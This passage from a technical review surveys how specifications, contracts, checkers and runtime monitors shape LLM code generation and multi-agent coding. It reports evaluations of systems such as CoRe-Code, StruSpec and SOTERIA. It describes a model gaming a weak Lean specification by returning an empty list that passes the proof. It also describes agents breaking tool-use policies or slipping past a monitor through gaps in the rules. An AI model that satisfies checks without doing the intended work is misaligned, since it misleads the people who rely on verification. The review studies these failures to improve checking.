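Another approach is to train the planner to write what the coding model can use. Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-Code*, begin by measuring how much the planner helps:

```
collaboration gain = 1 − (coder's pass rate alone) / (coder's pass rate with help)
```

A negative gain means the help makes results worse. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the gain would be about −0.15 with its own plans and 0.11 with GPT-5.6-Sol's. Dou and colleagues found that existing multi-agent systems often had little gain, and sometimes a negative one.

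The method trains one model at a time. First, the planner writes several plans for each problem, and a fixed coder writes several programs from each plan. The planner's reward depends on how many tests those programs pass and how fast their algorithms are, rather than on the plan's appearance. Then the planner's training stops, and the coder learns to write correct, memory-efficient programs from the planner's plans.

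Dou and colleagues tested each part of the method on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in May 2026. The scores are again percentages of problems solved at the first attempt:

| System | LiveBench | MBPP | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no added training | 32.8 | 67.7 | 21.3 | 6.2 |
| One model, reinforcement learning | 34.5 | 73.4 | 24.5 | 9.1 |
| Planner and coder, neither trained | 33.9 | 68.5 | 22.6 | 8.9 |
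| Only the coder trained | 35.3 | 71.3 | 25.4 | 10.2 |
| Only the planner trained | 36.7 | 72.9 | 26.7 | 9.7 |
| Both trained | 37.7 | 73.9 | 27.4 | 11.7 |

On three of the four benchmarks, training only the planner helped more than training only the coder. Fitting the plan to the coder seems to help at least as much as improving the coder. The fairest test of the handoff itself compares the trained pair, in the last row, with the single model that also had reinforcement learning. The pair scored 0.5 to 3.2 points higher, a modest gain for training and running two models.

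A coding model can also get better results with plans without seeing any in training. Wang and colleagues trained three small coding models on ordinary programming examples. This improved unaided coding in 20 cases, and in 19 of them it also improved the results with plans, while the other was unchanged. Some of the apparent improvement in plan-following is therefore probably an improvement in general programming ability.

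### Assertions inside the program

Test results show that a program is wrong but not where it departed from the plan. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) train models to place assertions at points inside the program. Their July 2026 system, SpecCoder, is unrelated to Li and colleagues' system of the same name.

Consider a program that merges overlapping intervals. It should sort them by starting point and then combine neighbours that overlap. Suppose the coding model sorts them by end point by mistake. For the input `[[10,20],[1,100]]`, the program returns `[[10,100]]` when the right answer is `[[1,100]]`. A plan in English might include the step "sort the intervals before merging", and the faulty program arguably complies. An assertion placed just after the sort settles the matter:

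```
assert all(intervals[i][0] <= intervals[i+1][0]
           for i in range(len(intervals) - 1))
```

It fails on this input because 10 comes before 1, which identifies the sort as the faulty step.

Models are poor at writing such assertions without training. Le-Anh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B often produced assertions that failed on correct programs or that no faulty program could violate, such as a check that a list's length is at least zero. To create better examples, they introduced realistic one-line faults into correct programs. A teacher model then proposed assertions and revised them after seeing how they performed. The researchers accepted an annotated program only if every assertion held throughout the correct runs and caught at least 90% of the relevant faulty versions.

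Some training examples contained a fault, but their assertions still described what the program was meant to do. This matters for the handoff because assertions that only described the code the model was given would hold even where that code was wrong.

On 150 newer competition problems, training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's average score for assertions that held on correct programs from 63% to 81%, and the average share of faulty versions caught from 26% to 68%. After training, the 7B model caught an average of 78% of faulty versions, up from 17%, but its score for assertions that held on correct programs rose only from 28% to 44%. When one of the 7B model's assertions fails, the assertion itself is often wrong, and a coding model that changed the program to satisfy it might break a correct program.

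## One specification shared by agents working in parallel

When one coding model works alone, failures at the handoff come from a vague specification or from the model misreading it. Several agents writing one program can also produce parts that are reasonable alone but don't fit together, because the agents made different choices about something the specification left open.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, gives an example involving a Python class that keeps student records. A class combines data with the functions that use it, called methods. One special method, the constructor, sets up the data. Two agents each wrote half of the methods and had to guess how the class stored its data. One chose a list, and the other a dictionary, which looks up each value by a key:

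```
# Agent A
self.scores = []
found = [s for s in self.scores if s['student_id'] == student_id]

# Agent B
self.scores = {}
self.scores[(student_id, course_id)] = score
```

Both choices are sensible, since a list is simple and a dictionary makes lookups fast. But the merged class can have only one constructor. If it uses agent A's constructor, agent B's last line crashes because a list accepts only whole numbers as positions. If it uses agent B's, agent A's search fails as soon as there is a score to read. The merged class passed none of its 31 tests.

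### Removing detail from the specification

In March 2026, Chacón Sartori tested how much this problem depends on the specification. The experiment used 51 classes from ClassEval, a set of Python programming tasks, and specified each class at four levels of detail. The fullest level gave every method a docstring (a description inside the code) with worked examples. The second dropped the examples. The third simplified the descriptions and removed mentions of data structures, so an instruction to add to the `job_listings` list became "Publish positions". The last kept only the method signatures.

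At each level, one Claude Sonnet 4 agent wrote the whole class. Separately, two Claude Sonnet 4 agents wrote alternate methods without seeing each other's work. Their prompts gave them opposed instructions, one to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries. The single agent could see the real constructor, but the pair could not. An ordinary program then pasted the pair's methods into one class. The table shows the average share of tests passed:

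| Specification | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full docstrings with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Docstrings without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Signatures only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

The single agent and the pair both lost roughly 33 points as the specification became less detailed. The gap between them stayed between 29 and 35 points at every level of detail. If detailed specifications mainly helped agents coordinate, the gap should have been smaller with the fullest specification. Relative scores fit that idea better, since the pair passed 66% as many tests as the single agent with the fullest specification but only 44% as many with signatures alone.

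### Repairing the merged class

A second experiment, on 53 tasks, tested what would help a third agent combine the two halves. The first two agents again worked from signatures only. The third agent received both halves and either the signatures or the full specification. In half of the runs, it also received a conflict report, which an ordinary program produced by comparing the structure of the two halves. The report listed problems such as a field that was a list in one half and a dictionary in the other.

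| Merging agent's specification | Without conflict report | With conflict report |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures only | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Full | 88.9% | 82.3% |

The full specification raised the result to the level of a single agent with the same specification, which scored 88.3%. The conflict reports added nothing, even though the program that wrote them was fairly accurate. In the main experiment, 97% of the signature-only classes it flagged failed most of their tests, although it missed about a third of the failures. A report that two halves disagree doesn't show the merging agent which half is right. On the student records, the merging agent passed 14 of 31 tests from signatures alone, 2 when it also had the report, and 30 with the full specification.

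However, the merging agent may simply have rewritten each class from the specification. Given only signatures, it scored 52.7%, which was also close to a single agent's 55.8% in the main experiment. The two halves made no measurable contribution, so a system could have skipped the pair. The experiment shows that a full specification contains enough information to build a working class, but not that it helps an agent reconcile two incompatible halves.

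Telling an agent about another agent's work can help if the message includes what the agent needs to know. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) had GPT-5.5 write code that used functions from Django, a web framework, while a script changed those functions. The combined code failed in 97% of runs, although each part worked alone. A short message describing the change, such as the function's new name or an added argument, fixed 82% of runs. Xia, Wu and Park generated these messages from finished changes, so they were complete and accurate. Messages that agents write while they work may be less useful.

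### Coordination cost and hidden information

The pair in the main experiment had two disadvantages. The work was divided between them, and neither could see the constructor. Chacón Sartori separated these on 50 tasks by testing one agent and two agents, each with and without the constructor. These are the averages over the four levels of detail:

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
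| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

With the constructor visible, dividing the work cost 15.7 points, which Chacón Sartori calls the coordination cost. Hiding the constructor cost the single agent 11.2 points, the effect of hidden information. These add up to about 27 points, but the whole gap, from 72.3% to 41.2%, is 31. The remaining 4 points appear only when both disadvantages are present:

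```
31  ≈  16 (divided work)  +  11 (hidden constructor)  +  4 (both together)
```

The extra loss makes sense, because two agents that can't see the constructor can each invent a different one.

### Which conclusions survive

The main weakness of the design is that Chacón Sartori created the disagreement by giving the agents opposed instructions. Every pair received these instructions, even when both agents could see the constructor. The 16 points therefore measure the loss from dividing work between agents with conflicting instructions. Some of that loss would probably remain without the conflict, but the experiment can't show how much.

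Chacón Sartori replies that real agents also have different prompts and habits, which is plausible. Chacón Sartori also argues that the gap can't be an artefact of the injected biases, because it persisted when both agents saw the same constructor. That doesn't follow, because the agents still had the injected biases when they saw the same constructor.

Other experimental choices probably widened the gap. The pair ran at temperature 0.7 and the single agent at 0, so the pair's output was more random. Assigning alternate methods to different agents also meant that both wrote methods using the same data, where a designer would usually give one agent the whole class. Some failures were unrelated to coordination. In the student records, agent A's method for adding a student accepts two values, although the signature lists three. This is an ordinary misreading by one coding model, and it would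 have broken the class even if both agents had chosen lists.

Claude Haiku 4.5 showed nearly the same pattern as Sonnet 4, with the pair's score falling from 61.1% to 25.4%. Both models in the study came from Anthropic's Claude family, so their similar results are weak evidence about other families.

Two other studies found that pairs of agents succeeded less often than a single agent, even without any injected bias. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) gave each agent in a pair a different feature to add to the same code and let the two exchange messages. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that implemented both features. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks whose two halves had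 to share an interface. One agent with both halves succeeded 86% of the time, while two agents unaware of each other succeeded 57% of the time. Three open-weight models showed a similar drop, from 72% to 53% on average. In 53% of Opus 4.8's failures on these tasks, the two halves merged without a textual conflict but did not match in a name, a signature or the shape of some data.

The researchers chose or built these tasks to require coordination, so their results don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary work, where it may be rare. Xia and colleagues also tested agents on 417 pairs of real changes to Django and found interference in only one of 834 runs, though human reviewers may already have made those changes compatible. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attributed only 5 of 804 coordination failures in Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code to a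 missing interface contract. When these coding agents divide work, a main agent assigns it to helpers and may settle the interface first.

The gap therefore remains, and it extends well beyond one model family. The finding that richer specifications raise scores also holds, for one agent as well as two. The estimate that having to coordinate lowers scores by 16 points does not apply to agents without opposed instructions.

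### Contract-Coding

If agents fail because they make shared choices separately, a system can make those choices before dividing the work. Lin, Zhao and Shi (2026), in *Contract-Coding*, do this for whole programs. One agent drafts a contract from a short request, and a second reviews it for gaps. Other agents then write the files in parallel, each reading the full contract but none of the others' code. In the report's notation, with c₁ to c_N for the files, the method assumes that

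```
Pr(c₁, …, c_N | x)  ≈  M_P(p | x) · M_C(c₁ | p) · … · M_C(c_N | p)
```

Lin and colleagues claim that, given the contract p, no file depends on how another agent wrote its own file, but only if the contract covers everything the agents need to know about each other's files. A reviewing agent checks each finished file against the contract. If they differ, the file's author must either correct the code or propose a change to the contract.

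The researchers tested the system in April 2026 on Greenfield-5, their own set of five games and simulations, with ten runs of each. The abstract reports 47% functional success on Greenfield-5, but this is the score on the hardest task alone, a dungeon game with at least 15 files:

| Task | Contract-Coding | OpenHands | ChatDev | MetaGPT | Gemini Studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 100% | 100% | 93% | 70% | 100% |
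| Plane Battle | 100% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| City Sim | 87% | 63% | 45% | 30% | 87% |
| Snake++ | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 83% |
| Dungeon game | 47% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 63% |

The first four systems used GPT-4o, so comparing them is reasonably fair. Gemini Studio, a commercial tool, used the newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Three other commercial tools scored between 33% and 47% on the dungeon game.

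The 47% for the dungeon games is an average of three scores, not the share of games that worked. The scores were 90% for whether the program ran, 20% for whether it responded properly to the player and 30% for whether it followed the rules of the game. The contract seems to have helped the files fit together more than it helped the games behave correctly.

The system scored 47% on the dungeon game whether it wrote the files in parallel or one after another, but writing them in parallel took 232 seconds instead of 510. Removing the contract, however, lowered the score on Plane Battle from 100% to 65%. Without the contract, 18% of the planned parts were missing, so it probably helped partly as a checklist.

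Because every agent reads the same contract, an error in it can reach every module. Lin and colleagues accept that the first draft may be imperfect and rely on later agents to correct it. In one Plane Battle run, the contract gave the player's aircraft a position and health but no width or height. One agent followed the contract exactly, while another wrote collision code that needed both dimensions. The reviewing agent noticed the mismatch, added the dimensions to the contract and sent the first agent's file back for correction.

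This error was found because the two files disagreed. If the contract had given the wrong width, both agents could have used it and their code would have matched, as when the two agents in the earlier invented example shared a wrong reading. Lin and colleagues describe the repair but don't measure how often contracts contain errors or how many of those errors reviewers miss. In *CodeTeam*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that also defines interfaces in a contract before coding. They say that planning mistakes such as missing modules often carry through to the code.

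### What a shared contract must state

Agents that share data need a specification that describes the data's structure as well as the code's behaviour. "Return a student's average grade" could describe a method that reads a list or one that reads a dictionary. Under Parnas's rule, a module would hide that choice from its users, but two agents writing the same class both work inside the module, so the data structure is part of the interface between them.

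For the student records, a sufficient contract might begin like this:

```
students:  dictionary from a student's name to a record
record:    { name: text, grade: whole number, major: text,
             courses: dictionary from course name to score }

add_student(name, grade, major)         creates a record with no courses
add_course_score(name, course, score)   is the only method that changes courses
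```

The contract has to name the keys as well as the structure, because two agents can both choose dictionaries and still look for different keys. It also has to specify the type of every value that passes between modules. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, one agent's code returned file permissions as a whole number, while another agent's tests expected text such as `"755"`. Mismatches between the agents' assumptions caused nine failures when the main agent first ran everything together.

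The last line of the contract assigns ownership of state, which means it specifies which code may change a piece of data. Xia and colleagues show why agreeing on names and types isn't enough. One agent speeds up a shop's price lookups by keeping copies of recent prices, and deletes a copy whenever the existing update function changes that price. Another agent adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. If a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program can keep returning 100. Both agents used the right names and types, but neither had a rule that every price change must also delete the copy.

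Each file also needs an owner. Li and colleagues attributed 213 of their 804 failures to agents writing to the same or related files at the same time, and 5 to missing interface contracts. Mediratta and colleagues studied pairs of agents that knew each other's tasks and had to change the same code in conflicting ways. Pairs that agreed on an owner for that code succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Agreeing on an owner may be easier on easier tasks, so ownership may not explain the whole difference.

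A contract that changes during the work also needs a record of who relies on it. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents register the parts of an interface they use. If the interface's owner revises one of those parts, the agents that registered it must read the new version before they can finish. With Claude Opus 4.6, owners made such revisions in 62% of 104 tasks, so an interface fixed at the start would often have been wrong or incomplete. Across five models and three benchmarks, teams using the system had average test scores 28% higher in relative terms than teams that exchanged free-form messages, though the system also shared agents' discoveries about the code. On the easiest tasks, a single agent still scored highest and took the least time.

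## Checking the code against the specification

The fourth premise in the case for specifications is that something catches violations. Putting a specification in the coding model's prompt makes the code more likely to conform, but another program has to run or analyse the code to check whether it does. The result is new information about how the code behaves, which wasn't available to the coding model when it wrote the code.

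### What tests, runtime checks and proofs cover

Lahiri distinguishes the methods of checking by the inputs they cover. For a function c with precondition P and postcondition Q, a pass establishes the following:

```
tests:           Q(i, c(i)) for each input i that the tests use
runtime checks:  Q(i, c(i)) for each input i the program has received so far
proof:           Q(i, c(i)) for every input i that satisfies P
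```

Suppose a coding model writes the library's `lend` function with `<` where it needs `<=`, so that nobody can borrow every copy on the shelf. The two tests given earlier, which request 2 copies and 6 copies from a shelf of 5, both pass. A runtime check that loans succeed exactly when the shelf holds enough copies would catch the error, but only when a reader asks for all 5. Dafny's verifier would reject the function before anyone used it, because the postcondition fails when the number of copies requested equals the number on the shelf.

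Tests leave gaps like this in practice. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, showed models some security and functional tests and hid others. Between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed a hidden one, depending on how the system used the visible tests. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, used formal verification to find flaws in about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's patches that had passed every test.

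To prove code correct, someone has to write the specification in logic, and an automatic verifier can run out of time even on correct code. A proof also rests on assumptions. Ma and colleagues verify only the code that a patch adds or changes, and describe the existing functions it calls with axioms, which the verifier takes as true. If an axiom is wrong, the program can fail even though the proof is valid. A failed proof does not show that the code is wrong either, since the proof may only lack an intermediate step. *ExVerus* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses counterexamples to help a model repair failed proofs.

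### A drum loop with late kicks

In *Executable but Wrong*, Ding (2026) built StruSpec, a checker for music programs written in Strudel. Strudel is a language for writing music in a web browser, and it describes patterns that repeat in cycles. A loop's tempo can be checked against the request, although whether the loop sounds good is a matter of taste.

In Ding's example, the user asks for a two-track loop at 120 beats per minute (BPM), with a kick drum on every quarter-cycle. The bass should play four notes per cycle, all between 36 and 48 on the MIDI scale, which assigns a number to each pitch. Without some sound settings, the generated program is:

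```
stack(
  s("bd*4").late(1/8),                    // kick drum
  note("<c2 eb2 g2 bb2>").s("sawtooth")   // bass
)
```

The program runs and produces sound, but `late(1/8)` delays every kick by an eighth of a cycle, so the kicks fall at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 instead of 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. A compiler would not report this as an error, because delaying a pattern is legal.

StruSpec extracts a contract from the request, which in simplified form is:

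```
tempo:        120 beats per minute
onset grid:   each kick starts at a multiple of 1/4 cycle
pitch range:  36 <= bass note <= 48
event count:  exactly 4 bass notes per cycle
scope:        cycles 0 to 4
```

The contract includes only requirements that a computer can check, and leaves open the choice of sounds and the quality of the music. The loop takes no input, so the check has to cover a span of time rather than a range of inputs. StruSpec runs the program for four cycles and records each note's start time as an exact fraction. The onset rule requires the start time to be a multiple of 1/4. The first kick starts at 1/8, so it breaks the rule. A pass would cover only the notes in these four cycles.

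The checker then gives the repair model a counterexample with named fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Kicks start at multiples of 1/4 cycle |
| Witness | The first kick starts at 1/8 |
| Expected | The nearest allowed times are 0 and 1/4 |
| Source | The part of the program containing `late(1/8)` |
| Cause | The pattern `bd*4`, followed by the delay |
| Preserve | Tempo, bass range and bass count, which are already correct |

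The last row appears to contain a mistake. Strudel plays one note per cycle from a list in angle brackets, so this bass line has one note per cycle instead of four. Ding presents the counterexample as a simplified illustration, and running the program should expose the second violation.

### Three verdicts and a loop that only the checker can end

StruSpec returns "violated" if any event breaks a rule. It returns "satisfied" if no event breaks a rule and the record of the relevant cycles is complete. Otherwise, it returns "unknown", for example when the program uses an unsupported feature or lacks an expected track.

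Without the "unknown" verdict, missing evidence could look like success. If the checker can't find a kick track, it also can't find a kick at the wrong time, so a checker that only looked for violations would pass the program. The whole contract is "violated" if any obligation is violated, and it can't be "satisfied" if any obligation is unknown.

When a program fails, the repair works as follows:

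1. The repair model receives the program and the counterexample, and proposes a new program.
2. StruSpec confirms that the new program uses only supported features, then runs it over the same cycles.
3. It checks the whole contract again, including the obligations that the old program met.
4. If every obligation is satisfied, the loop ends. If not, the model receives new feedback and tries again until it runs out of attempts.

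The model can't end the loop by declaring the program fixed. Deleting the bass track wouldn't work either, because the new program would fail obligations about the bass.

This arrangement depends on a reliable checker. Ding therefore wrote an independent implementation of Strudel's timing rules and compared it with the official one on 100,000 generated programs. The two implementations agreed on all but one program, which exceeded its computing budget.

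### Which feedback helps a model repair its code

In August 2026, Ding reported results for 4,000 programs written by DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of these, 81.03% compiled but only 15.98% met every hard constraint. StruSpec found a violation in 48%. The check was inconclusive for the other 36%, nearly always because the programs did not compile or did not produce a complete record of both tracks.

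Ding then gave two models 600 failed programs to repair, with up to three attempts each. In one condition the model received a general message about the failure, and in the other a localized counterexample like the one above:

| Repair model | General message | Localized counterexample | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 5.17% | 16.00% | 10.83 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.33% | 19.17% | 14.83 points |

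The checker judged the repairs in both conditions, so the gain measures the value of detailed feedback, not of checking itself. Most repair attempts still failed. In 142 of the 600 cases, the contract referred to a track that the program could not have, so no musical feedback could help. Ding later collected 192 requests with agreed track names. Counterexamples led to 17 repairs with GLM-5.2 and 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 0 and 1 for general messages. But 125 of the 192 original programs had failed before StruSpec could identify a musical error.

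It is less clear which details produced the gain. On 600 simpler faults, with one attempt each, Ding varied whether the model saw the offending event and whether it saw the event's location in the code. The success rate stayed between 82.67% and 85.00% in all four combinations, so neither detail explains the gain by itself.

Ray and Goyal suggest a possible explanation in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026). They had models plan moves in 50 small text adventure games and varied the feedback after an illegal move. With the original error message, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 28% of the games. Naming the illegal move and its position raised this only to 36%, but adding a list of legal moves raised it to 72%. The same information in prose gave 70%, so the structured format made little difference. Liang and colleagues also found almost no difference between structured feedback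 and raw test logs; the two gave the same outcome in 453 of 465 comparisons.

A counterexample can help in a similar way if it points towards an acceptable answer. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation. Accuracy was 55.4% with no feedback, 80.0% when a checker listed the requirements that the model's answer violated, and 98.5% when the feedback also included a counterexample. Each counterexample was a state of the machine that obeyed the requirements but contradicted the model's answer, so it gave the model an example of permitted behaviour. However, the same checker graded the final answers, and the task was not programming.

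When the feedback already explains the repair, a counterexample may add little. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) compared feedback for code repair with and without a program that generates failing inputs. When the feedback already included a verdict and a diagnosis, adding the program improved the result in only 3 of 12 settings, by at most 1.6 points. These studies suggest that a model benefits most from learning what correct behaviour would be. This would also explain why the conflict reports described earlier did not help an agent merge two halves of a class.

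This evidence does not prove that repairing a program is better than writing a new one, and Ding did not compare the two. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of mathematical proofs, distinguishes whether feedback improves repair from whether repair beats a fresh attempt, because a repair improved by feedback can still do worse.

Because the counterexample has fixed fields, an ordinary program can make some repairs without a model, such as removing a constant delay or moving a note into range. Trying these rule-based repairs first raised success on 1,200 failed programs from 85.42% to 91.17% and used 78.7% fewer model calls. But 936 of those programs contained deliberately inserted faults, and the rules solved every one. On the 126 programs from experts' requests, trying the rules first did slightly worse than using the model alone, although the difference could be due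 to chance.

### Showing the contract before the first attempt

If a contract helps after a failure, it seems natural to show it to the coding model at the start. Ding tested this on 200 requests, with four models and three repetitions, so each condition had 2,400 attempts:

| What the model received | Programs that met the contract |
|---|---|
| Request only | 23.17% |
| Request and correct contract | 18.67% |
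| Request and contract parsed from it by a model | 17.54% |

Ding's explanation is that the contract was redundant. The request already stated every obligation, so the contract gave the model a second, longer version to reconcile with the first and translate into code. After a failure, by contrast, running the program adds evidence that was not in the request. This agrees with the information argument, though the counterexample adds information only about the program's behaviour, not about the user's intent.

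The detailed results partly support the idea that having to translate a contract makes it harder to follow. The correct contract improved compliance with onset rules by 8.75 points and with pitch rules by 4.08, but lowered compliance with tempo rules by 15.58. StruSpec's full contract separates the beat, the cycle and the number of beats per cycle, so a model has to convert between them to set the tempo. The problem may therefore be how this contract expresses tempo, rather than contracts generally. The effect also varied by model, from a loss of 11.83 points for GPT-5.6-terra to almost no change for GLM-5.2.

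The models may have relied mainly on the request and treated the contract as a distraction. Only 7.67% of the parsed contracts were equivalent to the correct ones, yet they lowered success by only about one point more than the correct ones did. If the models had followed the contracts closely, replacing correct ones with mostly incorrect ones should have lowered success further.

Ding says the explanation came after the results and that testing it would require contracts of the same length with different layouts. The evidence for a before-and-after difference also comes from two separate experiments, one comparing a contract with no contract and the other comparing detailed with general feedback on programs that had already failed. A single author ran both on one small music language, and the requests left nothing for the contract to add.

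Showing a model a specification in advance can help when it adds detail that the request lacks. Liang and colleagues showed models security tests before they wrote any code. This raised success on hidden tests in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in two, with an average gain of 19.3 points. Success rose from 22.2% to 73.3% with Qwen3-32B on one benchmark, but fell from 89.1% to 81.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on another. The tests probably made security requirements concrete that the requests had left vague. However, with only 31 tasks, none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

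The schema in Narasimhan's Joern experiment also helped from the start, but ordinary code translated it into the query, so the model didn't have to. A system can also give the contract only to the checker and let the coding model work from the request, which worked best in Ding's experiment.

### Contracts on tool calls

Some agents act directly through tools instead of writing a program for later use. An agent that handles airline bookings might call one tool to look up a reservation and another to cancel it. If the agent cancels the wrong flight, testing the result afterwards is too late, so the check has to come before the call.

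*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two kinds of specification. A tool contract covers a single call. For a payment tool, the precondition might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and the postcondition might guarantee a confirmation number. A policy rule covers the trace, the full record of the agent's calls with their inputs and results.

One airline policy is that an agent must check that no flight in a reservation has already been flown before cancelling it. With the names slightly simplified, the rule is:

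```
∀ c : Cancel-Resv.  ∃ c′ : No-Flown.
    c′ ≺ c  ∧  c′.reservation = c.reservation  ∧  c′.result = true
```

Every cancellation c must follow a call c′ to the tool `No-Flown` that was for the same reservation and returned true. The sign ≺ means "happened before". An agent breaks the rule if it checks only reservation RES456 and then cancels RES123, or if it checks RES123, gets false and still cancels it. A precondition on the inputs to `Cancel-Resv` couldn't express this, because those inputs don't include the agent's earlier calls.

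Soteria checks twice that the agent follows the rules. Before acting, the agent writes a plan in a small language that lists the possible steps and the conditions for moving between them. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny and tries to prove that every path through it obeys the rules. In the worked example, the plan is to look up a reservation, calculate how long ago the customer booked, and cancel if this was within 24 hours. The proof fails because no path calls `No-Flown`, so the agent has to revise the plan.

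The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each call before it runs. The monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and evaluates the relevant rules. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 too early, the monitor blocks the call and returns an instruction to use `No-Flown` first. The agent can then follow the plan to continue.

Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor can't check such a rule at the time of the write, but a proof can show that every successful path through the plan includes the later step.

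In November 2026, He and colleagues reported tests on 207 tasks with four models. They compared Soteria with an agent without checks and with three existing systems that check calls at runtime. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without breaking a rule:

| Tasks | Model | No checks | Best existing system | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
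| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Toolathlon consists of long tasks involving files, documents and a command line. Soteria had no violations in any run, but its design nearly guarantees this because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. The success rates are more informative. On the retail tasks, both of these models succeeded less often with the existing systems than with no checks at all, which suggests that blocking a call helps little if the agent doesn't know what to do next.

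Safety checks still reduced task completion on Toolathlon. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% of tasks under Soteria, compared with 30.2% without checks if rule violations are ignored.

The proofs accounted for little of the overall improvement. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 44% of the time with an unproved plan and 46% after He and colleagues added the proof step. Adding reusable sub-plans raised this to 50%, and adding the monitor raised it to 60%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the proof step made no difference and the monitor raised success from 38% to 62%. The advantage over existing systems also depends on how many attempts the agent has to write a valid plan. With three retries instead of eight, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50.8% over five runs, against 48.0% for the best existing system, and the margins of error overlapped.

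### Passing the check and being right

A check can detect only behavior that its specification rules out. In one experiment by Liang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed every visible test in all 55 runs, yet five of the programs failed hidden tests. The repair step never started because no visible test failed, so allowing more rounds of repair would not have helped.

Proof has the same limit. One airline policy in He and colleagues' experiment sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula listed for this rule accepts either amount, and a separate rule requires only that the flight be cancelled or delayed. As listed, neither rule links the amount to whether the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent could therefore pay $100 per passenger for a delay, and the payment would pass both the proof and the monitor.

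The researchers reviewed these rules by hand, clause by clause, then corrected some and added others while auditing the results. A stricter monitor would not prevent the overpayment, because the payment breaks none of the monitor's rules. Somebody has to compare the rules with the policy to find what is missing.

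## Errors that the specification introduces

The fifth premise in the case for specifications is that the specification matches the user's intent. Coding models and verifiers both take the specification as given, so an error in it can pass through both into the finished program.

### Kinds of error

A small search function illustrates the main kinds of error. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes a sorted list and a value k and returns the first position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent. For the list `[10,20,20,20,30]` and k = 20, the right answer is 1.

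The second, third and fourth rows below adapt faulty specifications from their paper, and the others are invented:

| Error | What the specification requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted behaviour | The right position when k is present, and nothing when it is absent | A program may return 0 for a missing value |
| Wrong behaviour | A position that holds k, in every case | The correct answer −1 fails |
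| Postcondition too weak | Any position that holds k | The answer 3 passes |
| Precondition too strong | The right position, but only for lists whose values strictly increase | The example list falls outside the contract, so any answer passes |
| Wrong reading | Positions counted from 1, where the request left this open and the user meant 0 | The answer 2 passes and 1 fails |
| Copied from faulty code | The last position of k, because an existing program has a bug and returns that | The answer 3 passes and 1 fails |

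Omissions, weak postconditions and strong preconditions make a specification incomplete, and the other three errors also make it unsound. A precondition can also be too weak. If the contract above doesn't require a sorted list, the function has to work on unsorted lists too, and a verifier will reject an ordinary binary search that the user would have accepted.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

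Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, had models write code from formal specifications, along with a proof that a computer could check. One task came from CLEVER, a benchmark for Lean, which is a language for both programs and proofs. The function was meant to sort a list of whole numbers and keep one copy of each, so that `[5,3,5]` becomes `[3,5]`. Its specification, in plainer notation, had two clauses for an input list l:

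```
1. for every x:  x ∈ result  ⟺  (x ∈ l  and  result contains x exactly once)
2. result is in ascending order
```

One model wrote a function that returns the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof. To see why, take l to be `[5,3,5]` and the result to be `[]`. The first clause has to hold for every number x, whether or not it is in the input:

| x | x is in the result | x is in l | The result contains x exactly once | Right side of clause 1 |
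|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | false | true | false | false |
| 5 | false | true | false | false |
| 7 | false | false | false | false |

Both sides are false in every row, so they are equivalent and the clause holds. It also holds for any other input, because an empty list never contains anything exactly once. The second clause holds because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order.

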